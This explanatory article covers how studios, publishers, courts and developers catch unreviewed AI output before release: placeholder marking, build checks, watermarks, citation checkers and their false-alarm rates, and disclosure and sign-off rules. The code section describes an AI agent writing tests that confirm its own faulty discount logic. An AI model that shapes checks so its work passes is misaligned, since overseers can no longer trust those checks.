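Some teams reply that they can't judge a scene full of pink characters. Unity's *The placeholder asset problem* (2026) argues that playtesters can't separate how a game looks from how it plays. If a gray capsule slides across an empty plane, they may call the controls stiff, even if the same controls would feel fine with a proper character on a cobbled street.

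The argument is plausible, but Unity sells AI asset generators and offers little evidence. It cites a 2012 demonstration in which two developers made a block-breaking game feel different by adding screen shake, particle effects and animation, without changing its physics code. The demonstration supports adding movement and effects, but not finished paintings. Unity also concedes that gray boxes are fine for testing a jump or the layout of a level. For other tests it recommends a "visual minimum" of recognizable shapes, distinct colors and some variation in materials, which a team could provide without realistic art.

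Mackenzie's team tests the mood of emotional scenes with just a color or a dark texture behind the text and sound. Krekelberg's team makes so many sketches, color palettes and mood boards that everyone can look at a placeholder and imagine the finished scene. This probably works best in a small team. Outside testers haven't seen the mood boards, and a studio that sells its game on realistic graphics may need to see something close to the final picture.

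A Techdirt reader proposed a compromise: printing translucent text across the temporary texture. The team can still judge the colors and general look, and nobody will mistake the texture for final art. But lettering across a monster's chest would make it less frightening. A team that needs to see a scene exactly as players will see it has to use a mark that only software reads.

### Names, tags and folders

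A studio can add "temp" to the name of every placeholder and search for it before release. Another Techdirt reader correctly objected that replacing a placeholder takes more than swapping one file name for another, but the search only has to find the files so that artists can replace them properly.

A game engine can also add the mark automatically, though someone still has to remember to search for it. Unity (2026) tags everything its built-in generators make as AI-generated, and the tag stays with the asset. The company recommends treating this material as placeholder content, then searching for the tag before release and replacing whatever the studio doesn't intend to ship.

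The tag also records only that AI made an asset, not that anyone meant to replace it. According to Unity's *Manage materials*, the engine adds the label "Unityai" when a user generates something and applies it to an asset. A designer's rough sketch won't get the label, and neither will a picture someone made in ChatGPT and dragged into the project. If a studio ships some AI art on purpose, a search for the label will return approved and temporary assets together.

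Epic Games' Unreal Engine lets developers set a rule for when an asset goes into a build. One option in *EPrimaryAssetCookRule* allows an asset in development builds if something else depends on it, but never in production builds. This suits placeholders almost exactly, because a team can work with one for years without releasing it.

Such rules don't always hold. In *Level referenced by a level instance is still cooked*, a thread on Epic's forum, a developer had marked a level "NeverCook", which should keep it out of every build. The engine packed it anyway because another level contained it. The reply was that this is expected, since omitting a file that another asset directly requires would leave something missing from the game. But the developer pointed out that somebody can easily refer to a level by mistake.

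In *`Untracked` meta specifier not working for instanced BP components*, a developer recommends another Unreal setting, which excludes a whole folder no matter what refers to it. If a temporary painting is in that folder, the release will have a gap where it hung. Testers will probably report the gap if they play the production build, but it would be safer to stop the build and name the file.

### A build step that rejects unknown files

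A studio can add a step to its release build that looks up the status of every file.

```
problems = empty list

for each asset packed into the release:
    fingerprint = hash(asset contents)
    status = register.look_up(fingerprint)

    if status is "temporary":
        add asset to problems, "still temporary"
    else if status is not "final":
        add asset to problems, "no status"

if problems is not empty:
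    print problems
    stop the build
```

The register is the studio's record of which assets are temporary and which are final. The blocking step starts from the files in the release rather than the register, so that it also checks placeholders nobody recorded. It identifies each file by a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. If someone overwrites an approved painting with another picture, the hash changes and the new picture has no status. A lookup by file name would give the new picture the old one's approval. However, somebody has to approve a file again after every small correction.

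The build check has to reject files with no status because people forget to mark things. Suppose a game has 20,000 assets, 500 of them are temporary, and the team forgot to mark 20 of those (4%). If the check accepts files with no status, the build succeeds and the game ships with 20 placeholders. If it rejects them, the build stops until somebody decides the status of each one.

This strictness creates a lot of work, because the studio also has to approve all 19,500 finished assets. A team that first runs the step the night before a deadline will face thousands of failures, and may mark everything as final to get the game out. It is better to run the step every day from early on, and have it give warnings during development and block only release builds.

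Existing tools differ in how they treat unknown items. According to Epic Games' *unreal.PrimaryAssetCookRule*, Unreal packs an asset classed as "Unknown" if something else depends on it. Developers therefore don't have to label every ordinary asset, but an unmarked placeholder can end up in the finished product.

Tools that merge code are often stricter about missing test results. Prow's *Configuring Tide* describes a merge tool from the Kubernetes software project that treats unrecognized checks as required by default. On GitHub, teams can queue changes before merging. If a required check hasn't reported a result by the time limit, GitHub treats it as failed, according to GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*.

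### Checks that don't stop the build

Unity lets studios run their own code at the start of a build, which is a natural place to check for marked drafts. The sample code in Unity's *IPreprocessBuildWithContext* blocks all builds on Thursdays. But a small programming mistake can let the build continue even after the check finds a marked draft.

To stop a Unity build reliably, a check has to raise a BuildFailedException. If it only logs an error, the build stops only in strict mode. One team explained in *How to make Unity Cloud build fail in IPreprocessBuildWithReport* that its checks only logged errors. Developers could see the errors when they built the game on their own computers, but they seldom built it there, and Unity's cloud service completed its builds despite the errors.

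Unity's *OnPreprocessBuild of IPreprocessBuildWithReport is not called when clicking Build* reports that if the code raises a general error instead of the particular one, the build fails when started with the "Build And Run" button but not with the "Build" button. An older version of the feature, which Unity's *IPreprocessBuildWithReport* documents, runs only when the studio builds the game itself, so a placeholder in a separately built content package would get through.

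A studio can test for all of these mistakes by adding a file marked as temporary and seeing whether each kind of build stops.

A check can also stop builds for no good reason. In the forum thread *Error*, a team reports that after it moved to Unreal 5.7, one of its build machines kept failing with an error about missing or excluded content, while almost none of the others did. The team suspected faulty stored data. If a check often stops builds needlessly, people will start to ignore it or turn it off.

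### Comments and flags that block a merge

Programmers can put the mark in the code itself. Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, has a check that searches changed files for the words "DO NOT SUBMIT" and reports an error if it finds them. A programmer who pastes in trial code from a chatbot can type those words above it.

The wording of the marker matters because Chromium's check for TODO comments only gives a warning, and only if the comment names no owner. The comments that Al Mujahid and Imran found would have caused a warning at most.

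The published code of the "DO NOT SUBMIT" check also shows some gaps. It looks only for capital letters, so "do not submit" passes. It reports only lines that the current change adds or edits, so it won't find a mark already in the shared code. It also passes anything that isn't text, so it can't block a temporary image.

A flag can cover a whole change instead of a few lines. GitLab's *Draft merge requests* explains that a merge request (GitLab's name for a pull request) with the "Draft" flag can't merge, even if it meets every other condition. Prow also blocks changes with labels such as "do-not-merge/work-in-progress". A team could have its coding agents open every change as a draft, so a person has to act before the code can merge. But that person can remove GitLab's flag with one click, without reading the code.

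### Provenance metadata and invisible watermarks

Image generators can add marks too. One kind is provenance metadata, which is machine-readable data attached to a file that records how the file was made. The main standard comes from C2PA, an industry coalition. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non Synthetic Content* (2026) describes these records as tamper-evident, meaning that software can detect whether somebody has altered them.

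C2PA specifies the source type "trainedAlgorithmicMedia" for a file that a generative model made. A build step could check every image for this value and stop the build if the studio hasn't approved an image that has it. The sample record in the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Writing assertions and actions* also names the software that made the file, which could help a studio find out where an image came from.

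According to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Gets Serious About Detecting Fake Images* (2026), OpenAI announced in May that its images would contain both C2PA metadata and SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google. The watermark is part of the image itself, so it may survive when the metadata is lost.

Uploading an image, taking a screenshot of it, resizing it or changing its file format can remove or break its metadata, according to OpenAI. Game artists often resize and convert images, so a studio should read the metadata from the original file when someone first adds that file to the project. ChatGPT may also remove metadata. A user reported in *Are C2PA metadata chunks intentionally stripped from images uploaded to ChatGPT?* that an OpenAI image passed the company's verification tool, but that the copy available inside a chat contained only the basic picture data.

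If an artist pastes a generated portrait into a larger poster, the poster is a new file and may not keep the portrait's metadata. The C2PA standard can mark the part of an image that AI changed, but only if the artist's software writes that information.

A studio can infer very little from a missing mark. The verification tool gives no definite conclusion when it finds none, according to maxrave.dev's *OpenAI adds SynthID watermarking and previews a public image verification tool*. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* notes that the makers of many other image generators have little incentive to add marks. A studio also can't reject every unmarked image, because hand-painted images have no mark either. Provenance marks can therefore help a studio catch AI images missing from its register, but they can't replace the register.

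Marks also do nothing unless somebody looks for them, and evidently nobody at the studio behind *Neverness to Everness* checked its seahorse picture for a watermark. Parker reports that the game's updates come out in China a week before the rest of the world, and players there found the watermark that week. A program that searches images for the logos of common AI tools might have found it before release. The register would not have helped if somebody had already approved the picture as final.

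### Searching for chatbot phrases

A remark that a chatbot leaves in an article is an accidental marker. A publisher could search for such remarks the way Chromium searches for "DO NOT SUBMIT".

Chatbots don't use fixed wording for these remarks, so a list of phrases taken from the one in Dawn would have missed those in the Telegraph and Marie Claire Australia. A broader search, such as one for any sentence that offers to rewrite the text, would catch more of them but also raise more false alarms.

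An article about Dawn's mistake would trigger the check too, because it would quote the remark. Chromium's programmers had a similar problem and split "DO NOT SUBMIT" into two pieces in their own script so that the check wouldn't reject the script. Publishers can't split up their quotations, so the program should ask an editor to confirm the passage instead of blocking it.

The search has to cover every place the final text appears. Bristol Live's remark was in a Facebook post, which a search of its website's articles would have missed. An editor who gets an alert should compare the article with the last version before the chatbot edited it, not just delete the remark.

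Text watermarks might eventually help identify chatbot text after someone has deleted the remark. OpenAI is introducing them for ChatGPT users in the European Union to comply with the EU's AI Act. A newsroom would need a way to detect these watermarks, which would cover only one company's chatbot in one region.

### Evidence that marking reduces escapes

The documentation is good evidence of what these tools do when people use them correctly. It doesn't show how often people mark their drafts or whether the check runs, and whether the tools reduce escapes depends on both. The developers who recommend ugly placeholders speak from experience and give no figures. Several of those ScreenHub interviewed also oppose AI art on other grounds, though Sawyer's warning applies to any temporary art that looks passable.

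The incidents are some evidence that a mark alone isn't enough. The seahorse's watermark, the metadata in the music for *The Binding of Isaac* and the programmers' comments in Al Mujahid and Imran's study all failed to keep the material out.

A studio could measure how well its check works by counting the placeholders it stops and those that people find after release. If the check stops 45 and players later find 5, it caught at most 90%, since players may have missed some. The studio would still not know how many of the 45 its artists would have replaced anyway. To estimate that, it could run the check on some projects without alerting anyone or stopping the build, then count how many of the flagged placeholders are still there at release.

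## Checking drafts against outside records

To catch an invented reference, a person or a program has to look it up in a record that the drafter did not write, such as a database of published papers, a court's own opinion or the recording of an interview. A build check will miss it because the check can block only what somebody has marked, and nobody marks invented references. Looking up the reference tests the draft's content, so it can work even when everyone believes the draft is finished.

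### Three questions about a citation

Anyone checking a citation has to confirm that the source exists, contains the quoted words, and supports the claim. A draft can cite a real source that doesn't contain the quote or support the claim.

Steven Howe, a court-appointed lawyer in Kentucky, filed two briefs based on AI drafts in an appeal over a client's prison sentence. His staff had uploaded court documents to CoCounsel, an AI platform from the legal database Westlaw, which produced the drafts. According to the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), the sources he cited were real, but three quotations did not appear in them. His main brief also said that the court had reversed a sentence increase in an earlier case, when it had upheld the increase. The judges became suspicious partly because the file was still named "CoCounsel Skill Results".

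*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that by October 19, 2026, 933 of the 2,203 matters in Charlotin's database involved a real authority that did not support the point it was cited for. A program that only checks whether sources exist would miss those errors.

### How a reference checker works

Automatic reference checkers deal mostly with the first question. They differ in detail, but a typical one goes through five steps.

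1. Extract. The program finds the reference list and splits it into single references. In a PDF, a column or page break can cut one reference in half or join two together.
2. Parse. It picks out the title, authors, year, journal and DOI, a permanent identifier that many publishers give their articles. Some checkers use a language model for this, and *Hallucination Detector* (2026) reports that one such tool gave different results from run to run.
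3. Query. It searches for the title or DOI in databases such as Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex.
4. Compare. It measures how well the closest record fits the reference. In *CiteCheck* (2026), a language model sees both and scores the match from 0 to 10, so it doesn't have to judge from memory. A lenient comparison lets errors through. *CiteAudit* (2026) describes a reference to a real preprint with the wrong authors that several other systems accepted.
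5. Flag. It reports references with a poor match or none.

A reference that the program can't find may still be real. Zhao, Tang and Qian looked up 17,443 AI-generated citations in Crossref and Semantic Scholar for *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026). Depending on the setup, 36% to 61% remained unresolved. They checked 100 citations by hand and found that many of the unresolved ones were fabricated, but the lookup alone couldn't show which ones.

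### Five checkers on the same references

In July 2026, Badalova and Mayr compared five current citation checkers on 104 references from three documents (*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*). They had verified every reference by hand and found 33 bad ones, with faults ranging from wrong authors to sources that nobody could find. The table gives each tool's recall (the share of bad references it flagged) and precision (the share of its flags that were right).

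| Tool | Bad references caught (of 33) | Good references flagged (of 71) | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 97% | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 94% | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 88% | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 73% | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 55% | 47% |

RefChecker missed only one bad reference, but it flagged half of the good ones. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms but missed 15 bad references. It searches local copies of three databases that mainly cover computer science, language research and physics, so it can't confirm many references from other fields.

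Badalova and Mayr blame errors in reading PDFs, incomplete records and gaps in the databases. Their sample is small, and the exact percentages could easily differ for other documents. They also counted wrong details as problems, so the recall figures cover both wrong details and invented references.

The precision figures are higher than they would be in the archives that researchers have audited, because almost a third of these references were bad. In those archives, fewer than 2% of references are invented.

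### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose a publisher checks 10,000 references, of which 40 (0.4%, close to the estimate for arXiv) are fabricated. Its tool catches 95% of fabricated references and wrongly flags 2% of real ones. It would flag 0.95 × 40 = 38 fabricated references and 0.02 × 9,960 ≈ 199 real ones, so only 38 of its 237 flags, or 16%, would be correct.

In general, if p is the share of references that are fabricated, r is the recall and f is the share of good references that the tool flags,

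precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

Raising recall to 100% would find two more fakes and hardly change precision. Halving the false-alarm rate f to 1% would remove about 100 false alarms and raise precision to 28%. Developers therefore gain more from reducing false alarms than from catching the last few fakes.

A reviewer now has to follow up 237 references instead of 10,000, which takes about 20 hours at five minutes each. But five out of six flags will be wrong, so the reviewer shouldn't treat a flag as evidence against an author. After clearing ten false alarms in a row, the reviewer may also not look hard at the eleventh flag. Only two of the 9,763 references without a flag are fake, so the absence of a flag is much more reliable than a flag, at least on whether the source exists.

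Sakai and colleagues checked the references their software had flagged by first trying any link, identifier or page numbers, then searching the web for the title. They called a reference invented only if they found no such work, or if the closest one differed in at least two key details, such as the title and the authors. This rule protects an author who got one detail wrong, but it misses some fakes.

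This work is easier for authors than for publishers. At 39 references per paper, the 10,000 references come from about 256 papers, so the average author would have fewer than one false alarm to check. An author who has the source open can dismiss it in a minute. If only the publisher runs the tool, its staff have to check all 199 false alarms.

A false-alarm rate of 2% is also optimistic. At the rates in the July comparison, RefChecker would find 39 of the 40 fakes and wrongly flag about 5,050 good references. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested 13 other checkers, 12 of them language models without search tools, on references with 14 kinds of error. It calculated that if 2% of references were bad, about 16% of the flags from the most precise checker, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would be correct. Gemini also missed more than half of the bad references. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 92% of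 them but flagged 16% of the good ones.

Database access alone didn't solve the problem. When GPT-5.1 was allowed up to five lookups per reference, its recall rose from 84% to 97%, but its false-alarm rate rose too, from 41% to 48%. It tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, even though real papers are often missing from at least one database.

Kim and colleagues did better with two stages. A program with fixed rules first confirms or rejects the clear cases, and a language model looks up only the uncertain ones. The best versions caught 99% of the bad references and wrongly flagged about 4% of the good ones. The team developed the program alongside the test, so these are best-case figures. Even at these rates, if 40 of 10,000 references were fake, only about one in ten flagged references would be fake.

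Testing a tool only on known fake references doesn't show how often it wrongly flags real ones, because a tool that flagged every reference would get a perfect score. *Hallucination Detector* points out this limitation in its own test, which used 100 confirmed fakes.

### Gaps and fakes in the record

New papers are especially hard to check. In Kim and colleagues' test, GPT-5.1 without search tools flagged 76% of the real papers from 2024 and 2025, compared with 41% of the older ones. Looking up recent papers in a database doesn't always help, because databases can be slow to add them.

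In US law, the most complete databases charge for access. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested AI agents that could use web search and CourtListener, a free database. The test documents contained 132 correct citations that CourtListener's lookup could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as false. GPT-5 flagged 25%, because it more often looked for the case elsewhere before deciding.

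Outside records can also contain fakes. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the judge attached one of ChatGPT's invented decisions to his ruling as an exhibit. UNC Law Library reports that Westlaw and its main competitor, Lexis, at first added the full text of the invented case and linked the citations in it. They removed the text within days and now put a warning on rulings that discuss fake citations. Google Scholar's entries for nonexistent papers are harder to clean up because no judge has ruled them fake.

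### Matching quotations word for word

Given the full text of a source, a simple program with no AI can check a quotation by searching for the quoted words. The program has to ignore harmless differences, such as line breaks and the shape of the quotation marks, and allow for changes that writers mark with brackets. One of the false quotations in Howe's brief began "[m]ere presence", and a search for those exact characters would have failed even if the quotation had been genuine.

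*Verifiable by Construction* (2026) describes a system that combines this search with AI to check medical answers. A fixed program confirms that each quotation appears word for word in the cited source. A language model then judges whether the quoted words are enough to support the claim.

To check a quotation, the program needs the original source. It would have caught the false quotation in Ars Technica by comparing the article with Shambaugh's blog, but not by comparing it with the reporter's notes, which contained the same false words. To check the New York Times quotation, it would have needed a transcript of the speech.

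Language models can check quotations too, but they have no advantage over a plain search. Liu and colleagues replaced one or two words in real quotations with synonyms, and their GPT-5 agent caught 95% of the changes. An exact search catches all of them if it has the right text. Getting the text was often harder than checking it. About a fifth of the court opinions that the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, and GPT-5 caught only 53% of wrong page references.

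A quotation can also match its source and still mislead. Judges often summarize an argument before they reject it, so a lawyer can quote a court's exact words to support the opposite of what it decided.

### Whether the source supports the claim

Software is least reliable at detecting misstated rulings. Liu and colleagues' GPT-5 agent caught 83% of them, while weaker models caught around half. But across all kinds of error, only 41% of the GPT-5 agent's flags were correct. About a quarter of the citations in the data were bad, and in a real brief with fewer errors, an even smaller share of its flags would be correct. The coding agent Claude Code, running the model Opus 4.8, caught only 63% of the errors, but 76% of its flags were correct. A lawyer about to file a brief might prefer the GPT-5 agent, while a clerk screening hundreds of filings might prefer Claude Code.

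Checkers can also differ widely on the same text. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of unsupported citations ranged from about 3% to about 18% depending only on how strict the checker was. The checkers mostly agreed on which citations had support but disagreed on which to flag.

Checking a draft is difficult partly because the checker must decide what counts as support. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a cited case must be real and also apply in the right jurisdiction and at the right date, among other things. A checker that reads only the cited page may be unable to tell that a higher court has since overruled the decision.

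How a user phrases the question also matters. Demir gave models passages from court opinions and asked them to choose which ruling the court had cited. In 1,670 of 5,314 questions, the correct ruling was missing and the right answer was "none of these". Six general-purpose language models still picked a ruling in 38% to 86% of those questions. A user who asks a chatbot which of five cases supports an argument may therefore get a case even if none of them does.

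### Legal research tools that supply bad citations

Legal research tools retrieve documents from a database and then have a language model write an answer based on them. The tools consult this outside record before the model writes the answer, so the model can still misread the documents or go beyond them.

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put more than 200 questions to tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw. The tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. The team counted any answer that contained false information or wrongly claimed a source's support, so these rates cover more than invented cases. Lexis's tool answered 65% of the questions accurately, and Westlaw's answered 42%. In response to one test question, the Lexis tool applied a legal test for abortion restrictions that the Supreme Court had discarded in 2022.

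The study appeared in a journal in 2025 but tested 2024 versions. A newer comparison, Vals AI's *VLAIR*, used answers from July 2025. Three legal products scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%. All four did better than lawyers working without generative AI. On sources, the legal products scored an average of six points higher than ChatGPT.

These results are encouraging, but accuracy scores and hallucination rates measure different things. Neither Westlaw nor Lexis took part, so we can't tell from the comparison whether their tools have improved. Companies could also withdraw before publication. All the participants, including the lawyers, struggled with the one question that required a survey of all 50 states. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) reports that Westlaw advertises its product for such surveys as "one easy search".

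Several court decisions involve bad citations from tools made for lawyers. In February 2025, a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned three lawyers over eight invented cases from their firm's in-house AI tool, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Is This AI Rule Necessary?* Howe's false quotations came from CoCounsel in 2025 or early 2026. Demir reports that in October 2026 a federal court in New York reviewed filings whose author admitted taking statements of law from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. These decisions don't show how often the tools fail, but a lawyer who uses them still has to open the cited cases.

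The problem also occurs outside law. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites a study in which the sources did not support about 30% of GPT-4o's statements, even though the model had web search. For the paper itself, researchers checked every quotation reported by an AI tool against the original article.

### Tests, static analysis and AI reviewers for code

For code, the nearest equivalent to looking up a source is running the program. A test runs the program on an input and compares the result with an expected answer, which should come from outside the draft. Suppose a shop wants to take 10% off orders over $100, and an AI agent writes code that also discounts orders of exactly $100. If the agent also writes the test, it will probably set the expected price of a $100 order at $90, and the code will pass. A person working from the shop's rules would set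 the expected price at $100 and find the error.

Static analysis can find references in code to things that don't exist, much as a reference checker does. One project took 42 days to fix an undefined variable that the software used by Liu, Widyasari and colleagues could have found on the first day. About 14% of that software's findings were false alarms, compared with about half or more for the five reference checkers, but most of the problems it found were minor.

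A program can also search the public registry for every package named in the code. As with Google Scholar, a match doesn't prove that the package is the right one, because somebody may have published a package under a name that a model invented.

AI reviewers can comment on errors that no fixed rule describes, but how many they catch is unclear. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) examined pull requests from AI coding agents that had review comments but no formal decision. Projects merged 45% of those that only AI tools had reviewed and 68% of those that only people had reviewed. The AI tools may have stopped more bad code, or people may have lost interest in the pull requests they didn't review.

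Chowdhury and colleagues also examined 98 pull requests that projects closed without merging after only AI tools, including some static analysis bots, had reviewed them. In 60% of these, less than about a third of the comments concerned a substantial problem, such as a crash or a security risk. They conclude that the noise from the other comments contributes to projects abandoning the code. But they didn't rate the comments on merged pull requests, which may have been just as noisy.

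Developers seem to ignore most AI reviewers' comments. An earlier analysis cited by Chowdhury and colleagues found that developers addressed 60% of comments from human reviewers, but only 0.9% to 19.2% of those from AI reviewers. If an AI reviewer finds a serious bug and nobody acts on the comment, the bug still gets through. To measure what share of bugs AI reviewers find, researchers would have to plant known bugs and count how many the reviewers catch.

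### Whether an AI checker shares the drafter's blind spots

A model that checks references from memory is likely to have some of the same gaps as the model that wrote them. If neither has memorized a paper's author list, the checker can't detect the drafter's errors in it. In Kim and colleagues' test, swapped authors and slightly altered titles were the hardest errors for almost every model.

*CiteCheck* gives the checker the real record, which removes much of this problem. The errors the checker still misses come mostly from gaps in the record, and a second AI model won't help if it searches the same incomplete database.

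Reviewing code or a scientific argument takes more judgment than checking outside records, so blind spots that the writer and reviewer share matter more. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 248,641 AI-written pull requests that an AI tool had reviewed. In 84% of them, the same product wrote and reviewed the code. Three of the four products compared left more comments on their own code than on code from other products, mainly because a few pull requests had many comments. These counts give no sign that the products review their own code more leniently, but they don't show whether the reviews found the bugs. Using a different product as the reviewer may not remove shared blind spots, since two products can use the same underlying model.

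Reviews of scientific papers provide better evidence on overlap. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers. Two AI reviewers' criticisms overlapped by 21%, compared with 3% for two human reviewers, so a second AI adds less than a second person would. The AI reviewers could make only five criticisms per paper, which may have led them to pick the same obvious ones. But about a quarter of their criticisms were ones no human had raised, which is a good reason to use AI alongside human reviewers.

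Demir's experiment roughly measures how much a second model helps with citations. Gemini 3.8 Flash alone cited a wrong ruling in 18.4% of cases. When Demir accepted its answer only if a second model, pplx-decider, chose the same one, wrong citations fell to 9.4%, but the share of cases sent to a person unnecessarily rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. The second model repeated about half of Gemini's wrong citations, far more than would be expected if the two models' mistakes were unrelated.

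## Bans, disclosure, sign-off and penalties

A reference checker helps only if somebody runs it and follows up on what it flags. Organizations try to get people to take this care by banning AI, requiring them to disclose its use, making someone sign off on the result, or punishing whoever releases an error. Unlike a build check, none of these rules can block a file automatically, so each works only if it changes what people do before release.

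### Bans and hidden use

Several organizations had already banned the use of AI that put an unreviewed draft into their finished work. Dawn's policy forbade the AI edit of its car sales story, King Features did not allow AI-made content, and Judge Neals had told his staff not to use generative AI.

These cases don't show that bans usually fail. An employee who obeys a ban causes no incident, so incident lists contain only the failures. A ban probably reduces AI use, which leaves reviewers with fewer AI errors to catch.

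People who break a ban on AI have a reason to hide it, and the reviewer will read their draft as if a person had written it. Suppose staff use AI for 40 of every 100 drafts, and each of those 40 contains one error. Suppose also that a reviewer who knows about the AI looks up every source and misses 10% of the errors, while a reviewer who doesn't know just reads the text and misses 60%. If everyone declares their AI use, reviewers miss 4 errors. If a ban halves AI use and everyone who still uses AI hides it, reviewers miss 12 (20 × 0.6). The ban would have to cut AI use to 6 drafts or fewer for reviewers to miss fewer errors than they would with open use.

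These numbers are made up, and some people would hide their AI use even without a ban. The calculation also assumes that reviewers check declared AI drafts more carefully. In Judge Wingate's chambers, staff now print every cited case, so the check is the same whether or not a clerk admits to using AI.

Even a court may not find out which AI tool a lawyer used. According to Vaquill, Charlotin's database lists a tool for only 117 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers. Some of those tools are legal research products, which a firm's ban on ChatGPT alone would not cover.

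Employers can catch some forbidden AI use. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a Justice Department attorney who uploaded confidential documents to a public AI platform against department policy. The article says the department detected the first upload but doesn't explain how. Such monitoring may protect confidential documents, but it won't reveal that someone used a chatbot on their own phone and typed the answer into a brief.

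### What Steam asks developers to disclose

Valve, which runs the game store Steam, requires developers to disclose generative AI, and it rewrote the rule in January 2026. Video Games Chronicle's *Valve has ‘significantly’ rewritten Steam’s rules* reports that developers don't have to disclose AI-powered tools such as code helpers. The rule covers AI content that "ships with your game, and is consumed by players", according to the text in GosuGamers' *Steam revises AI policy while keeping generative content disclosure intact*. That includes artwork, sound, story text and translations. Developers must also disclose AI-generated marketing material.

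A studio therefore doesn't have to declare an AI placeholder that its artists replace before release. If they forget to replace it, the studio should declare it but can't, because it doesn't know the placeholder is still in the game. Pearl Abyss added its disclosure to Steam only after players found the paintings in *Crimson Desert*.

The form could still prompt a check, because a studio that wants to answer accurately has to search its release build for AI material, but a producer can also fill it in from memory. Valve is stricter about content that AI generates while someone is playing, since nobody can review all of it in advance. Notebookcheck's *Steam updates AI disclosure form* (2026) reports that developers must have safeguards for such content, that Steam may remove a game whose developer fails to control it, and that players can report problems, though only after seeing them.

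Steam's rule therefore mainly informs buyers. This helps people who don't want AI art, but studios that disclose more than they have to can draw criticism. Crystal Dynamics disclosed AI use in its remake of *Tomb Raider* and said the final content would be human-crafted. *‘Tomb Raider’ Remake Developed Using Some AI, Everyone Freaks, Crystal Dynamics Responds* points out that the revised rule did not require a disclosure if the final content was human-crafted. Other studios may conclude from the angry reaction that they should disclose as little as possible.

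### Disclosure to someone who can still act

A disclosure clause in a government contract can let the reviewer know about AI use before the public sees the work. Deloitte disclosed its AI use to readers only in the corrected version of its report for an Australian government department. If the contract had required Deloitte to declare AI use on delivery, the department could have asked for copies of the cited sources before publishing.

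The declaration alone would not have caught anything, because somebody at the department would still have had to open the sources. A stronger clause could, for example, require the contractor to supply the relevant page of every cited source and allow the department to refuse the report until its staff had checked a sample.

A disclosure is also more useful if it shows the reviewer where to look. Ropes & Gray, a law firm that tracks court orders on AI, describes a case in which a plaintiff without legal expertise cited false sources in good faith. The judge did not punish the plaintiff but required a sworn declaration with any future filing prepared with generative AI. The declaration must name the tool, highlight the passages the tool generated and confirm that they are accurate.

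### Florida's rule for anyone who signs a filing

Some local courts in Florida had ordered people to disclose AI use and certify their filings, each in its own way. On May 28, 2026, the Florida Supreme Court's *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration* replaced those orders with one statewide rule that doesn't require anyone to mention AI.

Since June 15, anyone who signs a court filing in Florida represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". Signers already had to represent that they had read the filing and that, to the best of their knowledge, there were good grounds to support it. The rule covers lawyers and people who represent themselves. Penalties range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case, and the signer gets a hearing before any penalty.

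Like Amazon's two-reviewer rule, Florida's applies whether or not somebody used AI, so a signer gains nothing by hiding its use. The new clause also omits the words "to the best of the signer's knowledge". Under a literal reading, a signer who honestly believes an invented case is real has still made a false representation, although the judge can decide not to punish it. The rule leaves unclear whether a lawyer who gives a real case's name and page correctly but misstates what the court decided has "accurately cited" it.

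The amendment adds no step to filing. People make the representation automatically when they file, and a brief with an invented case reaches the court as easily as before. Lawyers should know about the rule, but someone without a lawyer may never have read it or heard that chatbots invent cases. A checkbox on the filing form with the question "Have you opened every case you cite?" would at least raise the issue with them at the right moment.

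Other courts disagree about whether they need a new rule. The Fifth Circuit federal appeals court considered requiring certification but decided existing rules were enough, according to Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026). The Ninth Circuit ordered one law firm to certify its AI use and cite-checking in future filings for two years. This certification may work better than a general promise of accuracy, because a lawyer who hasn't opened the cited cases would have to lie about a specific task.

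### The lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee

Richard Rollo, a lawyer at Richards, Layton & Finger in Delaware, chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and trained colleagues. The firm's July 2025 policy required an experienced lawyer to check anything an AI tool produced. More than 200 employees had completed the firm's training on AI ethics.

In January 2026 Rollo filed a brief in a dispute over legal fees. He had used Perplexity Enterprise to help draft and condense the arguments. He was leading a pilot of the tool, which the firm had not approved for general use. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* reports that he gave the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself.

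The other side found invented quotations and statements of law within five days. Rollo filed a corrected version the next day, but the judge, Will (2026), pointed out in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* that it only removed the quotation marks and kept the false descriptions. It still cited one decision for a principle about the financial interests of company fiduciaries, but that decision was about spending corporate funds for personal benefit. Rollo also complained that the other side should have discussed the errors with him before telling the court. Will answered that there was "nothing to negotiate or compromise" about false citations.

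On July 1 she ordered Rollo and the firm to explain why she should not sanction them. She wrote that a lawyer can't give a paralegal, "much less" an AI program, the duty to verify a filing. She also asked what instructions the paralegal had received and whether the paralegal's corrections had made it into the final brief.

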